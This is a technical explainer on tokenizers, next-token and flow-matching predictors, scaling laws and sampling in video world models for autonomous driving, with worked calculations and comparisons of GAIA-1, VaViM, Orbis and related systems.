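Labels can influence the tokenizer through the perceptual loss. The pretrained network used for this loss is often VGG, an image classifier trained on photographs labeled with class names. *DriveUniTok* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses VGG alongside two other networks. The driving video needs no labels, but the tokenizer learns which differences matter partly from a network trained on labels.

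### A frame in 936 bytes

GAIA-1's images are 288 pixels high and 512 wide. Dividing both by 16 gives a grid of 18 by 32, or 576 tokens. The codebook has 8,192 entries, and since 8,192 is 2¹³, each token takes 13 bits. The compression is therefore

(288 × 512 × 3 × 8) / (576 × 13) = 3,538,944 / 7,488 ≈ 470.

The top line is based on three eight-bit colour values per pixel. Each compressed frame takes up 936 bytes, so all 4,700 hours at 6.25 frames a second would fit in about 100 gigabytes.

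Tokenization reduces each patch from 6,144 bits to 13. Road surface and sky can still be reconstructed fairly well because neighbouring patches are so similar, but small objects can lose more detail. Patches aren't processed entirely separately, since the encoder uses pixels beyond each patch's edges and the decoder combines neighbouring codes.

Take a camera with a horizontal view of 60 degrees and an image 512 pixels wide. Its focal length, measured in pixels, is

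f = 256 / tan 30° ≈ 443.

A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away then has a height of

443 × 1.7 / 50 ≈ 15 pixels,

which is about one token. If the pedestrian is half a metre wide, the image is only four or five pixels across, so most of the patch shows whatever is behind. The 13 bits have to describe both, unless the pedestrian happens to straddle two patches. A traffic light with a 20-centimetre lens is worse off, because at the same distance the lens is less than two pixels wide. If the tokenizer turned the red light grey, the total pixel error would hardly change.

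A detector's loss counts a labelled pedestrian as one object however few pixels it covers. That loss also trains the backbone, which can learn to preserve whatever helps to find people. Most video world models instead use a frozen tokenizer, whose weights are fixed before the predictor is trained. If a patch gets the same code with and without the pedestrian, the predictor can only infer whether the pedestrian is there from neighbouring patches and earlier frames.

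VaViM has the same grid of 576 tokens with a codebook of 16,384 entries. Bartoccioni and colleagues want, among other improvements, a tokenizer made for driving that better captures road markings, traffic lights and text on signs. Mousakhan and colleagues report that Orbis doesn't yet generate traffic lights and street signs reliably. That failure could come from the predictor as well as the tokenizer.

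Higher resolution would help. In an image 1,600 pixels wide, the width that nuScenes cameras record, the same pedestrian would be 47 pixels tall. But with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a full frame would need about ten times as many tokens.

Training the tokenizer on suitable images takes fewer resources. VaViM's tokenizer, LlamaGen, comes from general image generation. *DrivingWorld* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) trained a LlamaGen tokenizer further on driving scenes, which lowered its Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), here the statistical distance between real videos and their reconstructions, from 57.8 to 20.3. The paper's own tokenizer, which also looks at earlier frames when it chooses and decodes codes, reached 14.7 and presumably flickers less. None of these scores separately measures how well signs or traffic lights are reconstructed.

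### Discrete codes or continuous latents

A tokenizer can round its vectors to a codebook or pass them on as continuous latents. According to Xu, Leng and colleagues, codebooks are usually paired with predictors that choose tokens, as in a language model, and continuous latents with flow matching or the closely related diffusion method. Either kind of predictor can predict a video frame by frame.

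A codebook lets the predictor learn with the same logarithmic penalty as a language model. But the entry numbers don't show which codes are alike. Two codes might stand for slightly different shades of asphalt, yet confusing them incurs the same standard penalty as confusing asphalt with a lorry. Mousakhan and colleagues added a term based on the similarity of the codes to reduce this problem.

The discrete predictor missed small movements. It repeated the previous frame's code at about 45% of positions, whereas only 29% of codes stay the same in real video. Rounding to the nearest code may add to the problem, since a distant cyclist who moves by one pixel might not change which code is nearest.

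The continuous and discrete predictors used the same tokenizer. The last phase of the tokenizer's training skipped the codebook half the time, so the decoder learned to work with both rounded and unrounded vectors. The continuous predictor's clear advantage in long rollouts therefore can't come from a different encoder.

Most other comparisons also change the amount of information. Yao and colleagues tested several discrete tokenizers on driving images of 288 by 512 pixels. They report PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error where higher is better. The table also shows this as a typical error per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

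| Tokenizer | Bits per patch | PSNR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 14 | 23.1 | 18 |
| Orbis, with its codebooks | 28 | 25.9 | 13 |
| Yao and colleagues, aligned with DINO | 14 | 26.5 | 12 |
| Yao and colleagues, with depth and motion added | 48 | 26.3 | 12 |

Yao and colleagues probably benefited from training their own tokenizers on recordings from the same source as the test images. In the tests by Xu, Leng and colleagues, the continuous tokenizers of four large video generators scored between 31.35 and 32.36 on the same benchmark, which means a typical error of six or seven. Their large lead may not be due to continuous latents alone, because the images were prepared differently and the latents differed in size. Wan2.1's tokenizer, one of the four, uses about 9,200 numbers for each frame of this size. At 16 bits per number, that is nearly 20 times as much data as GAIA-1's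 codes, which may explain much of the improvement in sharpness.

Continuous tokenizers can also save space by combining frames. DriveUniTok represents five front-camera frames, covering about two seconds, with 584 vectors of 16 numbers each. GAIA-1 uses nearly that many tokens for a single frame. DriveUniTok's vectors also hold lidar depth and the car's path.

### Why developers align latents with DINO

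A tokenizer trained only to rebuild images won't necessarily give similar codes to a white car and a black one. The predictor then has to learn that both move like cars. Several teams therefore train the tokenizer to match features from DINO, a self-supervised model trained largely to produce the same output for differently cropped and altered versions of one photograph. In DINO's features, patches that show the same kind of thing tend to be similar.

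In GAIA-1, the loss term L_DINO pulls each patch's quantized vector towards DINO's feature for the same place, using the angle between the two. Hu and colleagues want the codes to describe what is in the scene rather than fine texture, and they expect texture to slow the predictor's learning considerably. Their pictures of the codes show similar values for patches of the same class, such as vehicles, road or sky.

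The evidence on whether DINO alignment improves reconstruction is mixed. When Mousakhan and colleagues added it to a small tokenizer, reconstructions got worse, with their statistical distance from real images rising from 9.3 to 12.2. They then gave each patch two codes, one aligned with DINO and one for visual detail, and the distance fell to 9.1. The change also greatly improved the discrete predictor's rollouts but barely helped the continuous predictor. Yao and colleagues found that alignment alone slightly improved reconstruction. Their encoder takes DINO's features as an input as well as using them as a target, which may explain the difference.

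Yao and colleagues also tested whether the codes are useful for driving by freezing each tokenizer and training the same small planner on its output. The planner's score on the NAVSIM benchmark, which combines safety, comfort and progress on a scale up to 100, rose from 85.5 to 89.4 with DINO alignment. Training the codes to carry depth and the car's motion as well raised the score to 90.9, but PSNR dropped from 26.5 to 23.9. Using four codes per patch instead of one brought PSNR back to 26.3 and raised the planning score to 91.8, apparently because a single code couldn't hold all the information. The last two steps aren't strictly label-free, because the depth targets came from another model's estimates, corrected with radar.

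Dropping the tokenizer and predicting DINO's features directly would save no space with the version used for Orbis 2. That version of DINO has 768 numbers per patch, as many as the colour values in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. When Mittal and colleagues tried direct prediction, the predictions lost coherence within a second. *VFMF* (2025) reports distorted shapes and unrealistic motion from the same approach, and much better results after a learned compression to 16 channels. A linear compression to the same size lost far more information than the learned one.

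Orbis 2 also uses 16 numbers per patch for its slower predictor. The encoder E learns from

L = ‖P(E(o)) − DINO(o)‖² + 0.1 · ‖D(E(o)) − o‖²,

where o is the image, P is a small network that expands the 16 numbers back into DINO's features, and D is a small decoder. This is the reverse of GAIA-1's arrangement, in which rebuilding the image is the main task and matching DINO is the minor one. The faster predictor has its own tokenizer, which concentrates on pixels. The compression hurts some classes much more than others: a simple readout that labels pixels by class scores 78 for buses on DINO's original features and 63 on the compressed ones, while its score for road stays at 95.

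## Training a transformer to predict the next token

Tokenization turns a driving clip into a long list of whole numbers, so a network that correctly continues the list is predicting the video. GAIA-1 and VaViM do this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Inside a causal transformer

The transformer first replaces each code with a vector learned during training. It then adds one learned vector for the patch's position in the frame and another for the frame's position in the clip. VaViM therefore needs only 576 + 8 = 584 position vectors for a clip of 4,608 tokens, and what it learns about the top left corner applies to every frame.

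The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in VaViM. Each layer starts with attention, which lets a position collect information from other positions. The network calculates three vectors for each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i then gives position j the weight

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and adds up the values in these proportions. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the exponent, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

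The condition m ≤ i makes the transformer causal. Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, since otherwise the network could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it. If the codes are ordered row by row, a patch showing a cyclist's legs can use information about the cyclist's head from the same frame and about the whole cyclist from earlier frames.

After the last layer, the network gives each code in the codebook a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

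p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

During training the whole recorded clip is available, so the network can predict the codes at all 4,608 positions in a single pass, each from the true codes before it. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training fast, but the network is never trained on inputs that contain its own mistakes.

### The loss for three tokens

The loss is the average logarithmic penalty over the n tokens of a clip:

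L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(qᵢ | q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁),

where q₁, …, qₙ are now the recorded codes. Suppose a model gives the recorded codes at three positions probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02.

| Position | Probability of the recorded code | Loss | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

The mean loss is 2.30, the same as for a model choosing among ten equally likely codes each time, because −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. This equivalent number of choices, e^L for a mean loss L, is the model's perplexity. A VaViM model that had learned nothing would spread its probability evenly over 16,384 codes and have a loss of 9.70.

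The last column gives 1 − p, the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the recorded code's score. Training changes the weights to raise that score and lower the scores of the other codes. When a prediction is already right and confident, the slope is close to zero, so the prediction changes very little.

Every token counts equally here, so a pedestrian who fills one patch supplies only one of a frame's 576 predictions.

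### GAIA-1: video, text and actions in one sequence

At each time step, GAIA-1's sequence holds 32 text tokens, 576 image tokens and two action tokens, one for speed and one for the curvature of the car's path. A training sequence of 26 steps therefore has

26 × (32 + 576 + 2) = 15,860 positions,

and covers about four seconds. Hu and colleagues write the loss as

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ ln p(z_{t,i} | z_{<t}, z_{t,<i}, c_{≤t}, a_{<t}),

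where z stands for image codes, c for text and a for actions. Only image codes appear as targets, so the model doesn't learn to write captions or steer. The order within a step determines what can influence what. Text comes before the image and can affect the same frame, while an action comes after the image and can affect only later frames.

The training software randomly left out text, actions, or both, so a fifth of the examples had neither, two fifths had only actions, and two fifths had only text. The same network can therefore continue a video freely, follow a planned speed and path, or follow a description. Hu and colleagues also show it combining a text prompt for a bus with actions that make the ego vehicle overtake the bus, although these proportions include no examples with both text and actions.

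The predictor has 6.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Training took 15 days on 64 A100 chips and ran for 100,000 steps of 128 sequences each. That is about 14,800 hours of video, roughly three times the 4,700-hour collection.

A separate network with 2.6 billion parameters turns the predicted codes into video. The tokenizer's decoder handles each frame alone, so its output flickers. The separate network uses the codes to guide diffusion, which removes noise from a group of frames in many small steps. It processes seven frames at a time, with an overlap of two, and then adds frames in between to raise the frame rate from 6.25 to 25 a second. Hu and colleagues found that working backwards from the last frames made objects more stable and reduced flicker along the horizon.

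In GAIA-1, the transformer determines what happens in the video, to the precision of one code per patch, and the decoder adds detail that the codes may not contain. A crisp shop sign in the output is therefore evidence of a good decoder, but it doesn't show that the transformer predicted the sign.

### VaViM: an open version

Wayve's driving data are proprietary. VaViM, from the French company Valeo's research lab, is easier to study because Bartoccioni and colleagues released the code, the weights and the training procedure. It follows the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and takes no text or actions as input.

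| | GAIA-1 | VaViM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the predictor | 6.5 billion | 185 million, 318 million or 1.2 billion |
| Codes to choose from | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Tokens per time step | 576 image, 32 text, 2 action | 576 image |
| Length of a sequence | 26 frames, 15,860 tokens | 8 frames, 4,608 tokens |
| Training the largest model | 64 A100s for 15 days | 192 H100s for about 25 hours |
| From codes to pictures | Diffusion decoder for video | The tokenizer's decoder, frame by frame |

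VaViM's 59 million clips overlap heavily. There is roughly one clip for each frame extracted at ten frames a second, so most frames appear in eight clips. The model learns to predict each of these frames with varying amounts of context, from no earlier frames to seven, but the number of clips overstates how much different driving it has learned from.

Pretraining used 90% of these clips. A final phase, during which the learning rate fell, used about 2.4 million of the remaining clips, 2.8 million from the nuPlan driving dataset, and 76,000 from nuScenes.

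To find good training settings, the team tried 50 random combinations on a small network and then refined one setting on a medium-sized one. A method called maximal update parametrization adjusts each layer's learning rate and starting weights to its width, so that settings found on a small network also suit a large one. The search and the scaling experiments used 10,186 GPU hours, compared with about 4,800 for the final training run of the largest model, which has 1.2 billion parameters.

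### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Small training runs can also show roughly how good a large model will be. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a paper on driving models that also predict images, cites the 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that a language model's loss falls as a power law with model size, data and computation. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that many language models had been trained on too little data for their size, and that model size and training data should grow in proportion.

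Hu and colleagues tested whether this regularity holds for driving. They trained models with between 650,000 and 650 million parameters, measured the loss on roads that were not in the training data, and fitted the curve

f(x) = c + (x / a)^b,

where x is the amount of computation. With less than a twentieth of the final run's computation, the curve predicted GAIA-1's loss accurately. Its slope led the team to expect large further gains from more data and computation, but they published no values for a, b and c, so nobody else can work out how large.

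Bartoccioni and colleagues did publish their constants. Their formula separates the effect of the data, D, from that of the model size, N:

L(D, N) = 4.574 + 0.250 · D^(−0.279) + 0.326 · N^(−0.329).

The first term, 4.574, is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. Since e^4.574 is about 97, the predictor's uncertainty would on average equal that of a choice among 97 equally likely codes, out of 16,384 possible codes. That is 6.6 of the 14 bits in each code, so nearly half of the information in the codes would remain unpredictable.

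Some of this uncertainty is about traffic, but probably not most of it. The codes also record the exact texture of leaves and asphalt, which the model couldn't predict however much it learned about driving. The first frame of each clip also raises the floor, because the model has to predict it without any earlier video. The floor therefore depends on this tokenizer, frame rate and clip length, and doesn't measure how unpredictable driving is.

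The floor is also only an estimate. The team fitted five constants to six checkpoints (saved states of the network), three from each of the two smaller models. The formula still predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.003, but other sets of constants could give similar predictions in that range with different floors.

### Two problems with VaViM's published formula

Bartoccioni and colleagues define D as the number of clips and N as the number of parameters, not counting the vectors for the codes. If D is 53 million and N is 1.2 billion, the second and third terms come to only 0.002 and 0.0003. The predicted loss is then 4.576, practically the floor, whereas the contours on the team's own chart run from 4.87 to 5.29. They must have rescaled the counts before fitting. With D in tens of millions and N in hundreds of millions, the formula gives

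4.574 + 0.157 + 0.144 = 4.875,

which fits the chart, although other units could fit it too.

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later scaling study from the same lab, has a similar problem. It gives the loss of its models as 0.0595 + 0.1041 · N^(−0.2125) and also calls N the number of parameters, but the formula matches the measurements only if N is in millions. For the model with 1,143 million parameters, it then gives 0.0828, the measured value.

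The second problem concerns the best balance between data and model size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so for clips of fixed length the computation is proportional to N · D. With a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer clips. At the best balance, the gain from the first change equals the loss from the second. If A and α are the constants in the data term and B and β those in the size term, this means

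α · A · D^(−α) = β · B · N^(−β),

D = (αA / βB)^(1/α) · N^(β/α) ≈ 0.21 · N^1.18.

Bartoccioni and colleagues state the optimum as D = 1.384 · N^0.962, and their chart's legend gives almost the same relation with D and N exchanged, but neither version follows from their constants.

The difference affects the paper's conclusion that VaViM is under-trained. In the units above, the paper's relation gives about 150 million clips for the largest model, far more than the 53 million it trained on, while the derived relation gives only 40 million. In those units, doubling either the clips or the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.03, so neither is an obvious bottleneck. If D is in hundreds of millions instead, the derived relation gives 400 million clips, and VaViM is short of data. Readers can't tell which is right without knowing the units.

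### How far the scaling laws carry over

The best balance also depends on the tokenizer. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) trained next-token models on recordings of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. The best model size grew as C^0.49, where C is the computation, with a tokenizer that used 256 tokens per image, and as C^0.62 with one that used 540. With ten times the computation, the best model would be about three times as large in the first case and about four times as large in the second. VaViM's constants give an exponent of 0.46, even though it uses 576 tokens per image, so a driving team can't safely copy the value from either experiment.

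Besnier and colleagues' models use flow matching instead of next-token prediction, and their losses aren't comparable with VaViM's. They trained more than 200 models on up to 5,500 hours of driving and found that loss falls much more steeply with the number of clips a model trains on (average exponent 0.74) than with its size (0.21). But the improvement from more clips can level off early. Their fitted curve for a model with 135 million parameters levels off at a loss of 0.092, while a model with 447 million reached 0.0886 after ten million clips.

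Besnier and colleagues also trained the 135-million-parameter model on a small part of the video, repeated many times. Cutting 5,500 hours to 55, with nearly 200 passes through the same clips, raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours, the loss was much worse. They suggest that repetition does so little harm because flow matching adds new random noise on every pass, whereas a next-token model gets the same targets each time. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, VaViM's method needs more varied driving than theirs. In language models, according to work that Pearce and colleagues cite, up to four passes through the same text make almost no difference.

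*An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, 2025) reports that next-token vision models improve more slowly with added computation than language models do.

### From lower loss to better pictures

A lower loss is useful only if it leads to better predictions. In the game experiments by Pearce and colleagues, the loss and the quality of the generated video had correlations of about 0.8. For VaViM, Bartoccioni and colleagues gave each model four real frames and had it generate the next four, covering two seconds. They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower score is better.

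| Model | FID on nuScenes, first generated frame | Fourth generated frame |
|---|---|---|
| 185 million parameters | 23.9 | 39.8 |
| 318 million | 20.7 | 38.6 |
| 1.2 billion | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| Real future frames, encoded and decoded | 9.8 | 10.4 |

The last row shows how much of the error comes from the tokenizer alone. In the first frame, the largest model's error exceeds that level by 7.0, about half the smallest model's excess of 14.1. All three models had trained on some nuScenes video, but they ranked in the same order on KITTI, a German dataset that none of them had trained on.

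FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular car went the right way. In one of the team's examples, only the largest model continued a car's right turn, while the smallest generated a plausible street with the wrong motion. A better generator doesn't necessarily have more useful features either, since the largest VaViM was the worst of the three at labelling pixels by class.

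### Choosing one code from thousands

To generate video, the software has to use each list of probabilities to choose a single code. Hu and colleagues found that if it always chooses the most likely code, GAIA-1 gets stuck in a repetitive loop, as language models do.

Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of keeping its code from the previous frame, and the other 50% is spread over a hundred codes for different movements, none of which comes near 50%. Software that picks the most likely code will always keep the old one, even though the patch is as likely to move as to stay still. The new frame then repeats the previous one. Once it joins the context, it looks like evidence that the scene is still, which makes another repeat more likely.

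Drawing codes at random in proportion to their probabilities avoids the loop but sometimes picks implausible codes. Suppose all the implausible codes together have a probability of 1% at each position. A frame has 576 positions, so about six of its codes will be implausible, and the chance of a frame with none is 0.99^576, or 0.3%. Each implausible code also becomes context for everything after it. The model then has to continue a picture unlike any in its training data, where its probabilities are less reliable.

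GAIA-1 uses top-k sampling, a compromise between always taking the most likely token and sampling from all of them. It keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. If k = 2 and the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, these become 0.625 and 0.375. Hu and colleagues compared the methods by the perplexity of each token in a frame. Real frames alternate between predictable and surprising tokens. Always taking the most likely token produced almost no surprising ones, while unrestricted sampling produced some that were far too surprising. With k = 50, the pattern resembled that of real frames.

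The limit also removes some events that could happen in real life. If the code that would begin a child's step into the road is the sixtieth most likely, GAIA-1 can never sample it at that position. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but it is a problem for a simulator that should produce rare dangers at a realistic rate.

Text prompts change the probabilities in another way. Because GAIA-1 trained both with and without text, the software can calculate two sets of scores for each token and exaggerate the difference:

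s_final = (1 + g) · s_with text − g · s_without text.

The value g sets the strength of the guidance. If a code has a probability of 0.2 with the prompt "red traffic light" and 0.1 without it, setting g to 1 multiplies 0.2 by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 2, giving 0.4 before rescaling. Guidance makes the video follow the prompt more closely but reduces its variety, so Hu and colleagues lower g over the course of each frame and from one frame to the next.

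### 576 steps for one frame

The transformer processes a whole sequence at once during training, but it generates codes one at a time because each code depends on the one just chosen. GAIA-1 needs 576 steps to generate a frame, or 3,600 steps for each second of video at 6.25 frames a second. To run in real time, it would have to complete each step in less than 0.28 milliseconds.

GAIA-1's size makes generating video in real time very hard. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 13 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of them at every step. An A100 can read about two terabytes a second, so each step takes at least 6.5 milliseconds, and generating one second of video takes at least 23 seconds. Storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, as VaViM does, avoids recalculating them but doesn't remove this limit. Generating many videos together is much more efficient because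 the chip can read the weights once per step for all of them. Hu and colleagues note this advantage and acknowledge that GAIA-1 doesn't run in real time.

VaViM needs fewer steps, 1,152 per second of video, mainly because it generates only two frames a second. Other models produce more at each step. *WALL-SS* (2026) lists some that generate a whole frame or a group of frames, and others that start with a coarse picture and refine it.

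The Policy World Model, which Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Forecasting to Planning*, reduces a frame to 28 tokens and predicts them all at once. It can do this because a separate, more detailed encoding of an earlier frame supplies most of the scene's appearance. On a single A800 GPU it predicts about 40 frames a second, excluding the time to decode them into images.

### When copying pays

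Zhao and colleagues also found a problem with the next-token objective. At ten frames a second, up to half of a frame's tokens were the same as in the previous frame, and their model tended to predict tokens that don't change. Mousakhan and colleagues saw the same tendency in their discrete version of Orbis, which repeated codes from one frame to the next far more often than real video does.

A network can learn early in training to copy tokens from the previous frame, because this predicts the sky, the car's own bonnet and much of the distant scenery well. It learns to predict the other tokens much more slowly, because the correct answer differs from case to case.

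The remedy is to make unchanged tokens count for less. The team calls this the dynamic focal loss:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ · ln p(dᵢ | earlier frames),

where dᵢ is a recorded token. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the token differs from the one at the same place in the previous frame, and 0.4 if it is the same. Despite the name, this isn't the focal loss that object detectors use.

On OpenDV, the weighting cut the FVD (the statistical distance from real videos) from 211 to 118. The pixel error hardly changed, which suggests that the weighting improved the motion rather than the sharpness of individual frames. On nuScenes, a model trained on OpenDV and then nuScenes, with the ordinary loss in both stages, had an FVD of 239. Using the weighted loss in either stage alone lowered it to about 97, and using it in both lowered it to 67. Without any OpenDV training the FVD was 826, so the unlabelled video helped more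 than the weighting.

The weighting has a cost, because the loss no longer pushes the model towards the right probabilities. If a patch keeps its code with a true probability of 0.5, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives this outcome a probability of

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

The model thus learns to overestimate change. This may help offset its tendency to copy, but it would be a flaw in a simulator that needs realistic probabilities. A weight of 0.1 gave a slightly better FVD of 65 on nuScenes, but the team kept 0.4 because it led to better driving plans.

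Tokens that change aren't necessarily important. The codes for roadside trees change in almost every frame, while a lorry stopped 100 metres ahead stays in nearly the same patches until the ego vehicle gets close. The weighted loss would give the tree tokens full weight and the lorry tokens a weight of 0.4.

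## Predicting whole frames and keeping long predictions stable

GAIA-1 needs 576 steps to generate one frame. Most newer driving models are faster because they produce a whole frame, or several frames, at a time. But with either method, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small mistakes can grow until the street blurs or the car stops for no reason.

### One token, one frame or one chunk

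Developers can divide a video into units of different sizes. If q is a token, x a frame and X a chunk of several frames, the probability of the whole video is

token by token: P = Πₜ Πᵢ p(q_{t,i} | q_{<t}, q_{t,<i}),

frame by frame: P = Πₜ p(xₜ | x_{<t}),

chunk by chunk: P = Π_c p(X_c | X_{<c}).

All three factorizations are exact if the model sees the complete history, and autoregressive because each factor depends only on earlier units. They differ in how much the network must produce per step. With GAIA-1's codebook, each token has 8,192 possible values, but a frame of 576 tokens has 8,192⁵⁷⁶, so a model that predicts whole frames can't output a separate probability for each one.

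Generating video in larger units takes fewer passes through the network. Suppose a generator refines a frame, or a chunk of five frames, in 30 passes. One second of video at ten frames a second then takes 300 passes frame by frame or 60 chunk by chunk, compared with 5,760 token by token. Updating every patch in a pass takes more arithmetic than picking one token, but chips can efficiently process many patches in parallel.

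The unit of prediction also affects consistency. In token-by-token generation, each patch depends on the patches already generated but can't change them. If the first patches of a lorry look like a bus, the rest have to match. A frame generator can adjust all the patches in a frame together, and a chunk generator can also adjust the movement across several frames. However, a chunk generator may leave visible joins between chunks, and it responds late to new instructions. If a simulator produces 25 frames at once, at ten frames a second, a braking command could have no effect for up to two and a half seconds. Li, Landi and colleagues (2026) chose single frames for *FAR-Drive* for this reason, accepting that every frame then needs its own round of computation.

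### Whole frames from discrete tokens

DrivingWorld, developed by Hu and colleagues at Horizon Robotics, still generates tokens one at a time but processes the history only once per frame. In some layers, each position receives information only from the same position in earlier frames, while in others, all positions within one time step exchange information. A second module then uses the result to generate the next frame's 512 image tokens in order.

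The split saves a lot of computation. With two extra tokens for the car's heading and position, a history of 15 frames contains 15 × 514 = 7,710 tokens. Comparing every token with every other takes about 59 million comparisons, while the split version takes

514 × 15² + 15 × 514² ≈ 4.1 million.

The drawback is that a patch can't attend directly to a patch at a different position in an earlier frame, so information about a cyclist who moves sideways has to pass through two layers. The loss is still the logarithmic penalty for each token, so DrivingWorld is autoregressive over frames and over the tokens within each frame.

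RAYNOVA uses a different order within the frame. Xie, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *RAYNOVA*, describe each image by a series of token maps, from very coarse to fine. Their model predicts all the tokens of the coarsest map at once, then those of the next map, for all cameras together. With X_{t,k} for the maps of frame t at scale k, their formula is

P = Πₜ Πₖ p(X_{t,k} | X_{1,<k}, …, X_{t,<k}).

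The model is autoregressive over time and scale, but when it predicts a map, it uses only the coarser maps of earlier frames, although their fine detail is also available. Xie and colleagues tested this restriction on a small version of the model. The FVD was 124 with the restriction and 151 when the model could use only the same scale of the earlier frames. It was 454 when the model could use every scale, because it then copied details from the earlier frames instead of moving the scene forward.

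In *RAYNOVA*, a shorter article about the same model, Hu and Xie (2026) stress that the model contains no diffusion component. It produces 1.96 images a second, so a set of six camera views takes about three seconds. Xie and colleagues trained it with object boxes, maps and text descriptions as inputs, so it isn't label-free.

### Flow matching

Most of the continuous-latent models in this section turn random noise into a frame by flow matching. During training, the software mixes the latents of a real frame, x, with random noise, ε:

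x_τ = (1 − τ) · x + τ · ε,

where τ runs from 0 (the real frame) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the earlier frames, and learns the direction that leads from the frame to the noise:

L = E ‖v(x_τ, τ, earlier frames) − (ε − x)‖².

Here v is the network's output and E is the average over frames, noise and values of τ. Suppose one number in the latents is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct output is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting τ times this output from the mixture gives the original value, 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. To generate a new frame, the software starts from pure noise and takes many small steps backwards, and the network computes a new direction for each step. Orbis takes 30 steps.

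This loss is a squared error, which usually leads to blurry averages when there are several possible futures. Flow matching avoids this by moving from noise to a prediction in small steps. For example, if a latent is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the network can only point towards the average, 0, from pure noise, so a single large step would give the blurry average. But with smaller steps, if the value halfway along is 0.3, there is a 77% chance that it came from +1. The network then points mostly towards +1, and each further step makes the outcome clearer. Different starting noise can end at −1.

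*Epona* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is autoregressive only over time and uses flow matching to generate all 512 latents of a frame together. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters summarizes the last ten frames and the car's movements, and a network with 1.2 billion parameters generates the next frame from that summary. A much smaller network plans the car's path. Generating one frame on an RTX 4090 graphics card takes about two seconds with 100 steps, the setting used in the experiments, and about 0.3 seconds with ten.

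### Were continuous latents to blame?

When Mousakhan and colleagues started work on Orbis, the public video-diffusion models for driving broke down in long rollouts, while GAIA-1, which uses discrete tokens, seemed to remain stable. They compared discrete and continuous predictors to find out whether continuous latents caused the breakdown.

Both versions generate one frame at a time from the five before it. The continuous version uses flow matching. The discrete version starts with a fully masked frame, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the most confident predictions and repeats this for the rest. During its training, a random share of the tokens is masked, and the network learns to predict them using a cross-entropy loss.

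On drives with turns, the discrete version beat all the older models towards the end of 20-second rollouts, and the continuous version did better still. The older models' failures therefore can't be due to discrete tokens being necessary for long predictions. In small-scale tests with three tokenizer designs, the continuous version's FVD stayed between 240 and 249, while the discrete version's ranged from 533 to 1,331.

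The discrete version also flickered. Mousakhan and colleagues added a small network to clean up its frames, which improved them after about six seconds but made the earlier ones worse. The flicker probably comes from filling in many tokens at once, so this comparison doesn't show how a token-by-token model like GAIA-1 would have performed. The team also didn't find out why the older models failed. Those models may have inherited unsuitable motion patterns from the general video generators their developers started with.

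### Chunks from general video generators

General video generators usually produce a short clip all at once. Vista, a driving model built on one of them, generates 25 frames at a time and uses the end of each clip as the start of the next. Generation is autoregressive between clips but not within them, because the early frames of a clip can still change to fit the later ones.

In *Fine-flow Distilling Coarse-flow Video Generation for Long-Term Driving World Model*, Wang, Wu and Peng (2026) started from CogVideoX, a general text-to-video model. Extra training on driving video improved its pictures, but the motion still looked unrealistic, so they trained two versions. A coarse model predicts frames about a second apart, and a fine model fills each gap using the coarse frames at both ends. Widely spaced frames can lead to sudden changes of scene, so a short final phase trains the coarse model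 to match the fine model's output where their frames coincide. For videos of more than 110 frames, the FVD was 27% lower than Vista's and generation took 85% less time. Only the coarse frames are predicted purely from the past, because the fine model also uses the coarse frame after each gap.

Other developers add a mask to a general video generator so that no frame can use information from later frames, then generate frames or short chunks in order. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this streaming causal diffusion in *Video Generation Models as World Models*.

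| Model | What it adds at each step in time | How it fills that unit |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1, VaViM | One frame | Token by token |
| DrivingWorld | One frame | Token by token, from a summary of the history |
| RAYNOVA | One frame for every camera | Scale by scale |
| Epona, Orbis | One frame | All patches together, by flow matching |
| Vista | A clip | All frames together, by diffusion |
| Wang and colleagues | A longer segment | Coarse frames first, then the gaps |

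### Why mistakes grow

Teacher forcing trains every prediction on true past frames. During a rollout, predicted frames soon replace the true ones. Orbis keeps five frames of context at five frames a second, so after one second all of its input is its own output.

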